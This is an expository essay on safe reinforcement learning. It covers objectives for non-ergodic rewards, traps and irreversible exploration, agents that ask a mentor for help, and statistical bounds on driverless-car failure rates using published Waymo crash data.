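The risk of destruction differs from the coin-toss game because a designer can often deal with it without giving up expected value. In the delivery robot example, maximising the expected total leads to the safer choice once the horizon is long enough, but in the coin-toss game it leads to staking everything, whatever the horizon. Discussions of ergodicity often treat the two as the same problem. Baumann and colleagues, for example, mention the coin-toss game alongside Russian roulette, in which someone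 who plays once has a one in six chance of dying and someone who keeps playing is certain to die.

The difference is that the robot earned the same amount for every completed trip. If its reward on the route through the crowd instead grew by 2% with each completed trip, the gains would outweigh the 1% risk of destruction, because the expected reward would grow by a factor of 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098 per trip. That route would then have the higher expected total for a run of any length, although every robot that kept using it would eventually be destroyed.

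A long horizon only helps if the learning algorithm takes it into account. Most algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor for each step it is delayed, so distant rewards count for little. With a factor of 0.9 per trip and constant rewards, the route through the crowd is worth 817 points and the safe route 800, so the robot goes through the crowd even if its owner plans to keep it for twenty years. With a factor of 0.95, it takes the safe route. The discount factor therefore affects safety when an agent can be destroyed. Removing the discount doesn't help in the coin-toss game. Average-reward reinforcement learning, which maximises reward per step over an infinite run, doesn't help either, because it still averages over parallel runs first.

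### Three ways to train for long-run growth

If a designer knows that gains multiply, taking the logarithm is enough. Researchers have proposed three remedies for designers who don't know how rewards grow or prefer not to alter them.

Baumann and colleagues learn a transformation from data. They record a run and estimate how the size of the next change in total reward depends on the current total. They then construct a function that compresses the scale where changes are large and stretches it where they are small:

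h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u),

where v(u) is the variance of the next change when the total is u. In the coin-toss game, changes are proportional to current wealth, so v(u) is proportional to u² and the integral gives a logarithm. PPO trained on changes in the learned function reached a median of about 17,500 points. However, the recorded run came from an agent that staked everything. That is harmless in a simulator, but an agent with only one run cannot afford to collect such data.

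The same paper tests the idea on two standard control tasks, using a simple learning algorithm. On cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the transformation helped slightly when the pole was twice as long as in training. On a robot arm with one link 50% longer than in training, only the transformed version performed well. These results are averages over five runs and measure robustness to physical changes, so they are indirect evidence about long-run growth. The method also updates its policy only after each complete run, and its transformation depends only on total reward, although the right one might vary with the agent's state.

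Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, add long-run growth to the objective. Their agent maximizes (1 − λ) times the expected reward plus λ times the time-average growth rate, where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets the weight on growth. They estimate growth by adding up N successive rewards and taking the Nth root of the sum's absolute value, then restoring the sign. Most values of λ above zero improved on the same algorithm without the growth term on both cart-pole and Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing.

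The window for Lunar Lander was only two steps, hardly long enough to measure growth over an agent's lifetime. Taking a square root also shrinks large rewards relative to small ones, which may explain part of the improvement. The theory assumes reachability, so it doesn't cover traps, and Sheng and Baumann leave continuous spaces to future work. A designer also has to tune both λ and N.

In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) repeat the decision several times within each training episode, carrying the agent's wealth from one round to the next, without changing the reward or the objective. In their first test, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a risky one either doubles or halves it. An agent that maximises expected value takes the risk until the chance of halving reaches 53%, while one that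 maximises growth stops at 37%. DQN agents trained on single rounds switched to the safe action near 53%, and the switching point moved towards 37% as the number of rounds increased.

In the second test, agents chose how much of their wealth to put into a bet that either tripled the stake or cut it to a fifth. At even odds, staking everything maximises expected value, while staking 37.5% of wealth maximises growth. Agents trained on single rounds stayed close to the expected-value policy, while those trained on episodes of up to 20 rounds came close to the growth-maximising one. Training a single agent for all odds was harder and took longer.

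This works even though staking everything still maximises expected wealth after 20 rounds. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that typical outcomes dominate the agent's limited experience. With enough episodes, the rare large wins would appear and could pull the agent back towards risky stakes, as seems to have happened with PPO. Their DQN also used a training loss that, for large errors, pulls estimates towards the median instead of the mean, which may have contributed. Either way, the remedy depends on the agent underestimating the expected wealth from risky stakes, and more data could undo the benefit. A designer who knows that gains compound would do better to use the logarithm of wealth as the objective.

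### Penalising risk and limiting it

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning is an older approach that penalises uncertain outcomes. A popular version, dating from 1972, maximises the expected value of an exponential function of total reward. When Baumann and colleagues tried it on the coin-toss game, the risk-averse agents consistently learned to stake nothing, and the risk-seeking ones soon produced numbers too large for the computer to represent. They explain that the exponential suits rewards that build up quickly and then level off, as when a robot arm moves fast towards a target and slows down for the final adjustment. In the coin-toss game, expected growth speeds up instead.

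Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean gain works better here, and can approximate long-run growth if the multiple is right. With a stake of F, the mean gain per round is 0.05F and the variance is 0.2025F². Subtracting half the variance gives a best stake of 24.7%, almost the same as the 25% that maximises growth, because for small changes the growth rate is approximately the mean minus half the variance. Subtracting twice the variance would lower the best stake to 6%.

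Other risk measures, such as the average result over the worst 5% of runs, focus on the worst outcomes. A designer can estimate this average by simulating many runs, but a deployed agent gets only one. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) argues that the classical theory of risk measures, in its current form, is incompatible with continual learning, and extends the theory to that setting.

All these objectives allow the agent to accept more danger in exchange for more reward. If a car earns one point per metre and loses a million points for hitting someone, a policy that maximises expected reward will accept up to a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone for each extra metre. Under an explicit constraint, the car instead maximises progress while keeping the probability of a collision below a stated limit, and no amount of progress justifies exceeding that limit.

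The limit on collision probability should apply to the whole run, because a one-in-a-million risk per trip becomes about 2% over 20,000 trips. The designer also needs a reliable estimate of that probability, which is hard to get for rare events. A constraint on disasters doesn't help in the coin-toss game, where no single loss is a disaster.

### The dispute over ergodicity economics

The coin-toss game comes from *ergodicity economics*, a research programme that began with two papers by Peters in 2011. Its best argument is that an expected value averages over parallel copies of a system, but an investor cannot spend the winnings of her luckier copies. If she will face similar decisions many times, she should care about how her own wealth grows over time.

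The programme also offers an explanation for people's caution. In expected-utility theory, which Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738, people maximise the expected value of a personal function of wealth, whose shape describes their taste for risk. In ergodicity economics, the function follows from how wealth changes, so it is logarithmic when gains multiply and linear when they add. A person should therefore become more cautious when gains start to multiply, and David Meder and colleagues reported an experiment in which people's choices shifted this way. Baumann and colleagues add that this account doesn't rely on psychology, so it can also apply to machines.

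Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang objected in 2020 that expected-utility theory is static and makes no assumption about ergodicity, and that long-run growth can be a poor guide to a short-run decision. Their example compares a large, certain loss with a near-certain gain that carries a negligible chance of an even larger loss. In an extreme version, an agent that maximises growth would rather lose 99% of its wealth for certain than accept a 50% gain with a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

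They also criticised Meder's experiment because its conditions differed in ambiguity and in how hard the probabilities were to calculate. Adam Goldstein argued that expected-utility theory predicts a similar shift when applied over several periods.

In 2023, Oliver Hulme, Peters and colleagues answered another critique by analyzing the coin-toss game in detail. They showed that expected growth and time-average growth are equal when growth is measured using the logarithm of wealth. Verbruggen and colleagues, all coauthors of that reply, maintain that the use of the logarithm follows from the objective structure of the process, not from personal preference. Much of the evidence for the three training remedies comes from the same group of researchers, so independent tests would be valuable.

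The two theories make identical predictions when the utility function matches the transformation, so much of the dispute is about what justifies that function. A 25% stake will almost surely overtake any other constant stake if the game lasts long enough, but this doesn't prove that an owner should care only about the long run. A machine has no risk preferences of its own, so the designer has to choose on behalf of its owner, its passengers and pedestrians, who do.

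### Matching the objective to the task

The right objective depends partly on who bears the losses. If three agents play the coin-toss game with separate coins, stake everything and share their wealth equally after each round, the typical 5% loss becomes a gain of about 1.6% a round. With more agents, growth approaches the expected 5%. Expected value is therefore a sensible objective for a company that can pool many small, independent losses, but it is less suitable when one storm can hit the whole fleet.

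For an agent that reinvests its gains, such as a trading program, the logarithm is a good starting point if the odds are known and stable. If the chance of heads falls from 50% to 45%, the game still has a positive expected gain, but a 25% stake now loses about 0.5% a round. Staking 12.5% would reduce the loss to about 0.1% and give up only a quarter of the growth under the original odds. A designer who expects the odds to change has good reason to stake less than the formula recommends.

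A driverless car's rewards mostly add up from trip to trip, so compounding matters less than the risk of destruction. Its designer can reasonably maximise expected progress over the car's working life, with little or no discounting, and set a separate limit on the probability of serious harm. The car has to stay within that limit even while it is still learning which actions are dangerous.

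## Exploring when some mistakes cannot be undone

Suppose an agent has two actions that it has never tried. One leads to high reward and the other to low reward on every later step, and the agent can never switch. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent cannot tell in advance which action is which, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result. If Heaven gives 1 point per step and Hell gives nothing, an agent that picks at random earns on average half a point less per step than one that picks Heaven. A longer run does not reduce this loss, because the first choice is permanent.

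An agent can also lose reward by refusing to choose. If a third action, staying put, earns 0.4 points per step, an agent that stays put avoids Hell but earns 0.6 points less per step than it could have in Heaven. A delivery car faces a small version of this problem at a flooded underpass. The water may be shallow enough to drive through, saving ten minutes a day, or deep enough to destroy the car, and the surface doesn't show which.

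### What happens to an agent that tries everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter prove a theorem about what happens to an agent that never stops looking for Heaven. The theorem concerns a standard called *asymptotic optimality*. The value of a policy at a given moment is the discounted average reward it will earn from then on, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, the gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero with probability 1.

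Asymptotic optimality measures the best achievable value from the agent's current position, so an agent at the bottom of a ravine counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there. This makes it a much weaker requirement than low regret, which compares the agent with what was possible from the start. Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic MDPs fall into traps in environments that have them. The theorem shows that requiring only asymptotic optimality is also dangerous.

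It relies on a "No Heaven" assumption that the agent's value in the real environment does not approach 1, meaning the agent never reaches a situation where it collects nearly the maximum reward forever.

Suppose the agent keeps having the opportunity to carry out some behaviour, such as accelerating towards the edge of a quay for five seconds, but only ever does it three times. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the fourth attempt, after which every reward is the maximum. The agent never makes a fourth attempt, so it has the same experiences in both environments. But in the second environment it could have raised its value to 1 at any later opportunity, and the No Heaven assumption means that it is earning less. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

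By the same argument, an asymptotically optimal agent cannot stop after any other finite number of attempts, so it must repeat every such behaviour infinitely often. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call this result the "Try Everything" lemma.

Suppose that a behaviour, begun in a recognisable situation that keeps recurring, destroys the agent with probability at least ε. After N separate attempts, the agent survives with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. If ε is 0.001, this bound is 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 1% after 5,000. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if the opportunities run out. So with probability 1, destruction either happens or becomes inaccessible. The same proof applies to any other event.

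Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent "incapacitated" if it no longer has any way to get itself destroyed. They reason that a real-world agent in this position must have lost much of its normal capacity, like a car locked in a garage for good. They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose gap only has to vanish on average over time.

As a child, one of the three wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful, but he thought it very unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump.

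### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not give a time by which an agent will fail, so an agent could meet the standard and still work safely for fifty years, longer than a car usually stays in service. It also does not cover most practical systems. Many common exploration methods, such as taking a random action now and then, are asymptotically optimal only in a much narrower set of environments, and a car whose developers froze its weights before release does not explore at all.

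The paper's introduction is too broad in applying the results to any agent that cannot rule out a computable environment in advance. A later example in the paper is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward. AIXI gives every computable environment some prior probability, so it rules none of them out. But it may decide that exploring is no longer worth the risk, so it is not asymptotically optimal and the theorem does not apply to it.

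A simplified version of AIXI has two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the date will never come and 1/4 that it has already passed, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying B once at the start and going back to A if it fails has an expected value of 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from always choosing A. But if the agent tries B at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103, and the expected value of one more test is less than 0.46. The agent therefore stops trying B and will not discover the change if B starts giving a reward of 1 at step 200.

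An agent that stops exploring can avoid the fate the theorem predicts, but it may miss a change for the better. It isn't necessarily safe either, because a change for the worse can make its usual behaviour fatal. The theorem shows that a designer who demands eventual optimality in every conceivable world is asking for an agent that will sooner or later be destroyed or incapacitated.

### Where the missing knowledge can come from

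An agent facing Heaven or Hell needs information that it cannot safely collect by trial and error. Each practical approach gets this information from a different source and relies on an assumption that can become false when the environment changes.

| Approach | What it assumes | How a change can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation or recorded data | The simulator or the data already reflects the danger | A new hazard appears that nobody has modelled or recorded |
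| Exploring outwards from a safe region | Danger increases gradually, and the way back stays open | Ice forms in patches, or the return route floods |
| Learned resets and calls for rescue | The agent or a person can undo the mistake | A fall that used to be harmless now breaks the robot |
| Asking a mentor | The mentor knows a safe action and answers in time | The mentor's advice goes out of date |

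In a simulator, an agent can try both actions and restart, but it can learn which one leads to Hell only if the simulator's builders supplied that information, directly or through the rules they programmed. Simulation is therefore most useful when people know the rules but haven't worked out all the consequences. Engineers may understand tyres and suspension without knowing that a particular swerve at 70 km/h with a loaded roof rack tips the van over. An agent can discover this by tipping over thousands of simulated vans, but it needs information from the real road to learn that someone has stolen a drain cover.

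Recorded data has a similar limit, because the logs of careful drivers contain many examples of what to do but few of what happens to people who do otherwise. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet novel situations after deployment, however they were trained. The simulated driving agents trained only on highways met such a situation at roundabouts, where they failed.

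A halfway solution is to arrange part of the real world so that an agent's mistakes there do limited damage. Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare this to how parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. A test track with wide run-off areas similarly limits the damage from a car's mistakes while exposing it to real physics.

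### Exploring outwards from a safe region

Moldovan and Abbeel's method lets an agent explore only through actions that will probably leave it able to return. In 2016, Matteo Turchetta and colleagues proposed a related method that lets the agent take only actions that probably lead to states similar to those it has already observed. A car could learn about its grip this way in an empty, snow-covered car park. It would start at 10 km/h, where a skid is harmless, and try 12 km/h only once its results showed that a skid at that speed would very likely be harmless too.

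The risk of getting stuck builds up over excursions, as the risk of a collision does over trips, so the designer has to divide a single risk allowance among all the excursions the car will ever make. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that neither method has a regret bound. An agent that stays close to what it knows may never reach a much better region on the other side of a dangerous one.

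Exploring safely is also harder when the environment changes. A car that has driven across a ford may have established that it can get back, but only at the current water level. If the river rises while the car is on the far side, a region that was safe to explore becomes one the car cannot leave, even though it made no mistake.

### Learning without resets

Reinforcement learning experiments usually reset the agent to a starting position every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds or minutes of operation, according to Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*. For a robot in the real world, they consider it reasonable for a person to step in every few hours or days, or once every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. They built simulated tasks with resets this rare and found that agents trained with either standard methods or methods designed for this setting struggled,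 often getting stuck in one part of the environment.

A robot that has to reset itself must learn a second skill. To practise closing a door, for example, it must also learn to open one. Many methods therefore train a forward policy that does the task and a backward policy that returns the robot to a useful starting point. This only works if the robot can get back to that point, so a backward policy cannot help a car that has driven off a bridge.

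An agent can also get stuck without entering a trap in the strict sense. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect ingredients and make a salad in a small simulated world. Without resets, the agents ended up in corners and rarely earned any reward. They could have left the corners but had not learned that leaving could lead to reward.

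Agents that learned without resets did much better when their world changed more, for example when ingredients sprouted in new places more often or deer in a hunting task moved about more. They even outperformed agents trained with resets in a static world, although Co-Reyes and colleagues tested all of them in the original, less changeable version. The changes kept putting the agents in new situations, much as resets would. A changing world can therefore help agents learn, but it does not help a robot that has broken its arm.

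Some robots can call for a person when they are stuck. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, a method for tasks such as moving a mug around a table, where a mug that falls out of reach stays there until someone picks it up. A classifier trained on examples labelled by a person estimates whether the agent can still recover, and the agent asks for a reset if the estimated chance is below 50%. The learning algorithm also treats entering an irrecoverable state as worse than the lowest normal reward, so the agent learns to avoid such states.

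PAINT needs fewer labels because once the agent enters a trap, every later state in that trial is also irrecoverable. The person therefore only has to find the first irrecoverable state, which they can do by binary search. In a trial of 500 steps, the person checks the middle state, then the middle of whichever half must contain the first irrecoverable state, and finishes after about nine checks.

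| Simulated task | Labels a person gave | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with trenches, 200,000 steps | 3,260 | Fixed, every 500 steps |
| Moving a mug on a table | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | 2,083 | 124 |
| Two-legged runner that can flip over, 3 million steps | 8,748 | about 750 |

In the mug and peg tasks, the agents needed about one reset per 25,000 steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. The runner needed about as many resets as a version given a correct label at every step, which would have taken 3 million labels. These results are averages over five simulated training runs.

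The agents asked for help after the damage was done. This is acceptable when a person can pick up a mug or an administrator can undo a software command, but it is too late if the agent has hit a pedestrian. PAINT even benefits from the agent's accidents. In the maze, once the agent believed it was trapped, it moved at random to gather more examples of trapped states, and it learned less efficiently without this step. Xie and colleagues also warn that if the agent first meets irrecoverable states late in training, the classifier may misclassify them and the agent may call for help much later than it should.

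### Asking before acting

If even one mistake is unacceptable, the agent has to ask for help before it acts. Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent called Mentee that never explores on its own. It keeps beliefs about how the environment works and how its mentor behaves. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor take over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the action it believes is best.

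Because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of deferring to the mentor provably tends to zero. Its value also provably matches or exceeds the mentor's eventually. It may do better because it can combine what it has seen the mentor do in ways the mentor never tried.

Mentee's test environment was a 10 × 10 grid. Some cells contained dispensers that gave 1 point with probability 0.75, and each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on an average of 6.7% of steps and scored higher than the mentor did. It also scored higher than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

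The mentor knew every trap, which made this test easier. The guarantee is also relative to what the mentor would earn from Mentee's current position, so if Mentee is already in a trap, it matches a mentor who would be stuck there too. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself when acting on its own beliefs, because it may have generalised badly from what it has seen.

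### Why a perfect mentor is not enough

A stronger guarantee would compare the agent with a mentor who started from the same place and avoided the traps. The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues takes a first step by considering only catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding it for the whole run. The agent may ask a mentor what to do, but the fraction of steps on which it asks should shrink as runs get longer.

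In general, an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help provably cannot guarantee its own survival. Any such agent can face a situation where the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to.

The proof uses a state that is a single number between 0 and 1, such as a sensor reading, and divides this range into many sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which is safe in one section gives no information about any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the dangerous action adds a risk per step that peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, and about half its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but there are about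 450,000 of them, so the agent's chance of surviving is about 1 in 75,000.

The agent fails because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern. If the mentor followed a simple rule, such as braking whenever the reading exceeds some threshold, a few answers would show roughly where the threshold is. The positive results therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family simple enough to learn from examples. For many families, they also assume that the environment doesn't concentrate its states too precisely on the hardest cases.

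### Transferring advice between similar states

The positive results also need an assumption called *local generalisation*. If the mentor recommended an action in state s′, then taking that action in a nearby state s is almost as safe as taking the mentor's action for s. The difference in the probability of avoiding catastrophe is at most

L × (distance between s and s′),

where L is a constant. Suppose L is 0.0001 per km/h. If the mentor showed the car how to take a bend at 48 km/h, then copying that action at 50 km/h adds at most 0.0002 to the chance of a catastrophe. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far the present state is from earlier ones.

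Plaut and colleagues turn this into an algorithm in their 2025 paper. At each step, a learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then finds the most similar state in its store of advice where the mentor chose that same action. If that state is within distance ε of the current one, the agent carries out the proposal. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and stores the answer. It also asks on a small, random share of steps to keep training the learning algorithm.

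The proof that this works has three stages, which Plaut and colleagues call reductions because each turns a harder problem into an easier one. The example here uses a state described by two numbers and a run of a million steps, and it leaves out constants and logarithms.

The first reduction lowers the amount of feedback needed. Existing algorithms from learning theory make very few mistakes in predicting a mentor's choices, provided they learn the right answer after every step. Plaut and colleagues run such an algorithm on a random sample of the steps, here 100,000 out of the million, so it needs the right answer only for those. Mistakes are about as common outside the sample as inside it, so the total is about ten times the small number made in the sample.

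The second reduction limits the harm from each mistake. The agent acts alone only if it has earlier advice for a situation within a distance ε, here 0.01, of the current one. Otherwise it asks for help. Each mistake therefore adds at most 0.01 × L to the chance of catastrophe, and ten mistakes add at most 0.1 × L. About 10,000 of these requests are enough to cover a two-dimensional space at this spacing.

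The third reduction extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent can lose reward by choosing worse actions than the mentor would, or by ending up in worse states. The loss from worse states can last for the rest of the run. But if the total chance of being diverted to a worse state is about 0.1 and each of the 1,000,000 steps is worth at most 1 point, the expected loss from being diverted is at most about 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 points.

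This reduction answers a question the 2024 paper left open, at least under these assumptions. An agent can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor in an environment with traps and no resets, while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can eventually ask about every state. An agent driving a car cannot do this, because it never sees exactly the same scene twice.

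### The price in questions

With a state described by n numbers and a run of T steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Since the exponent is below 1, the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks, but very slowly if n is large. The table ignores constants and logarithms. Its figures for questions also apply to lost reward.

| Numbers describing the state (n) | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | How much longer the run must be to halve the share |
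|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 16 times |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 64 times |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 4.2 million times |

Describing a car's motion, the road surface and the surrounding traffic takes far more than ten numbers. With that many, a mentor who answers every required question is practically driving the car. The later analysis still improves on the 2024 algorithm, which had a higher exponent for questions, (4n+1)/(4n+2), giving about 250,000 questions for n = 2.

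The agent needs so much experience mainly because it must cover a many-dimensional space with examples, rather than because of traps. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 regret bound by Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko has exactly the same exponent as theirs, although it assumes that the agent can recover from every error. Their agent starts with no knowledge and learns only from its questions, so they expect that an initial set of recorded driving could considerably reduce the experience it needs. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

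The safety guarantee also takes effect slowly. An added catastrophe risk of 0.1 would be intolerable in a car. The bound on this risk tends to zero for longer runs, because the designer sets a stricter distance limit when planning a longer run, but with n = 2, reducing the bound tenfold takes a million times as many steps.

### When the mentor is slow, wrong or out of date

In these models the mentor answers within the same time step, but a person takes four seconds to look at the screen and understand the scene, and longer if they are already helping another car. In four seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres. The agent therefore has to recognise an unfamiliar situation well before reaching it, or be able to wait safely. A car can wait in a lay-by until the mentor answers, but stopping on a level crossing creates a new emergency.

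A mentor's mistakes also limit the agent's safety. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error on each step, only 37% of million-step runs end safely, and an agent that matches the mentor does no better. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues conclude that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

A mentor who watches and blocks dangerous actions interrupts the agent less, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter agree that this is better if the mentor can recognise every danger as it arises. But a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when an agent begins it. For example, an experienced driver who has never reversed down a spiral ramp with a trailer may not know when to stop an agent that tries it.

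Outdated advice is harder to detect. The guarantee for MDPs assumes that the environment's transition probabilities and the mentor's policy stay fixed. Suppose a mentor shows a car that it can cross a ford, and a flood later deepens the riverbed. If the water's surface looks the same, the car finds a close match in its store of advice and drives in without asking the mentor.

The random questions offer only limited protection. If the car asks on 10% of steps and makes one decision at the ford each day, it will cross nine times on average before it asks there. Even then, one new answer may not outweigh a long record of old ones. The mentor's knowledge of the riverbed may also be out of date.

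The car could discard its stored advice at regular intervals, as in the methods for forgetting old rewards, but it would then keep returning to the early stage of learning, when it asks for help most often. If it started afresh every 10,000 steps, the formula above suggests that it would ask on about 22% of steps with n = 2 and 66% with n = 10, however long it ran. Under steady change, the rate of asking never shrinks, just as dynamic regret per step does not.

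### When similar states are not equally safe

The mentor guarantee depends on how the agent measures similarity. A wet road and a road covered in black ice can look almost identical to a camera, so a car that compares images may apply advice about rain to ice. Plaut and colleagues give a medical example: the risk of cancer might jump once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. Local generalisation can then fail if the agent compares spots by size alone. A better description would place a 3.1 mm spot far from a 3 mm one, but someone has to know about the jump to build that description.

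Their algorithm assumes that the agent measures these distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They acknowledge that building such a detector is a major open problem. They also assume that the agent observes the whole state, which is not true when the road has black ice that the agent cannot see.

Adding a road-temperature sensor would help the car tell ice from water, but it would also add a number to the description of the state, so the car would ask more questions. With fewer numbers, the car asks less often but confuses more situations. A designer would want to keep only the numbers that affect danger, but which ones do can change with the environment. For example, road temperature hardly matters in a warm city until the first hard frost.

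A car without a mentor can still be warned of danger by smaller mishaps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person becomes more careful about food after food poisoning. A brief skid on a cold morning could teach a car to slow down before it meets a longer patch of ice. Their present model leaves this out because its agent learns only from the mentor's answers. Near misses would also help only with dangers that give some warning, and a car that slips at the edge of a quay may fall into the water the first time.

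## Estimating a failure rate from past operation

A limit on the probability of a collision is useful only if someone can estimate that probability. The most direct evidence is the car's operating record. As long as the car and its surroundings stay the same, a formula converts miles driven without a failure into an upper bound on the failure rate. The same formula shows how much of that evidence a change in the weather or software can invalidate.

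### The rule of three

Suppose a car has driven n miles without a failure, and each mile carries the same small probability p of a failure, independently of every other mile. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they keep satisfies e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, and

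p ≈ 3/n.

The *rule of three* puts the 95% upper bound on the failure probability at about 1 in 100 after 300 trials with no failures.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. A driverless fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. If one person died along the way, the 3 would become 4.7 and the fleet would need about 435 million miles.

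Measuring the rate takes far longer than bounding it. A count of x deaths has a 95% range of roughly x ± 1.96√x, so the fleet must record 96 deaths before that range is within 20% of the count. If deaths occur at the human rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that a 95% bound means a car with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing a clean record. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. To get a probability that the car is safe, the assessor must also say how likely each failure rate was before the test. If she treats all rates as equally likely, a car with n clean miles has a probability of n/(n + m) of driving the next m miles without a failure. After 300 million clean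 miles, the car has only an even chance of driving another 300 million without one.

All these calculations assume that nothing changes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) defends the RAND argument but says it holds only if the system and the way people use it stay the same.

### The published driverless record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Google's project became Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

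| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The Waymo figures come from the crash reports that US regulators require from every operator of automated vehicles. The human figures come from police reports and official mileage estimates, and exclude freeways. Waymo weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the figure for crashes causing any injury because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

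These percentages imply about 3 Waymo crashes with a serious injury or death, where the benchmark predicts about 58. A true average of nearly 9 such crashes could produce a count of 3 by chance, but 9 is still far below 58. The evidence is weaker in single cities. In Atlanta, Waymo shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes over 8.6 million miles, but the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human benchmark of 0.22.

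Deaths are too rare to compare separately, and Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles to do so. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, written when the company was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, estimated that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average US driver. The fleet has since grown quickly, but the total miles driven are still just short of the 275 million in the RAND calculation, which assumes no deaths.

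Small counts also weaken claims against Waymo. A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans puts Waymo's rate of fatal and serious-injury crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes disputes the report. One incident makes up a third of the statistical case. If the case rests on three crashes, the ride-hail rate would have produced two, and a difference of one could easily be due to chance.

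### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, made its own comparison of driverless Waymo cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each Waymo crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They found 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% range: 60% to 75%).

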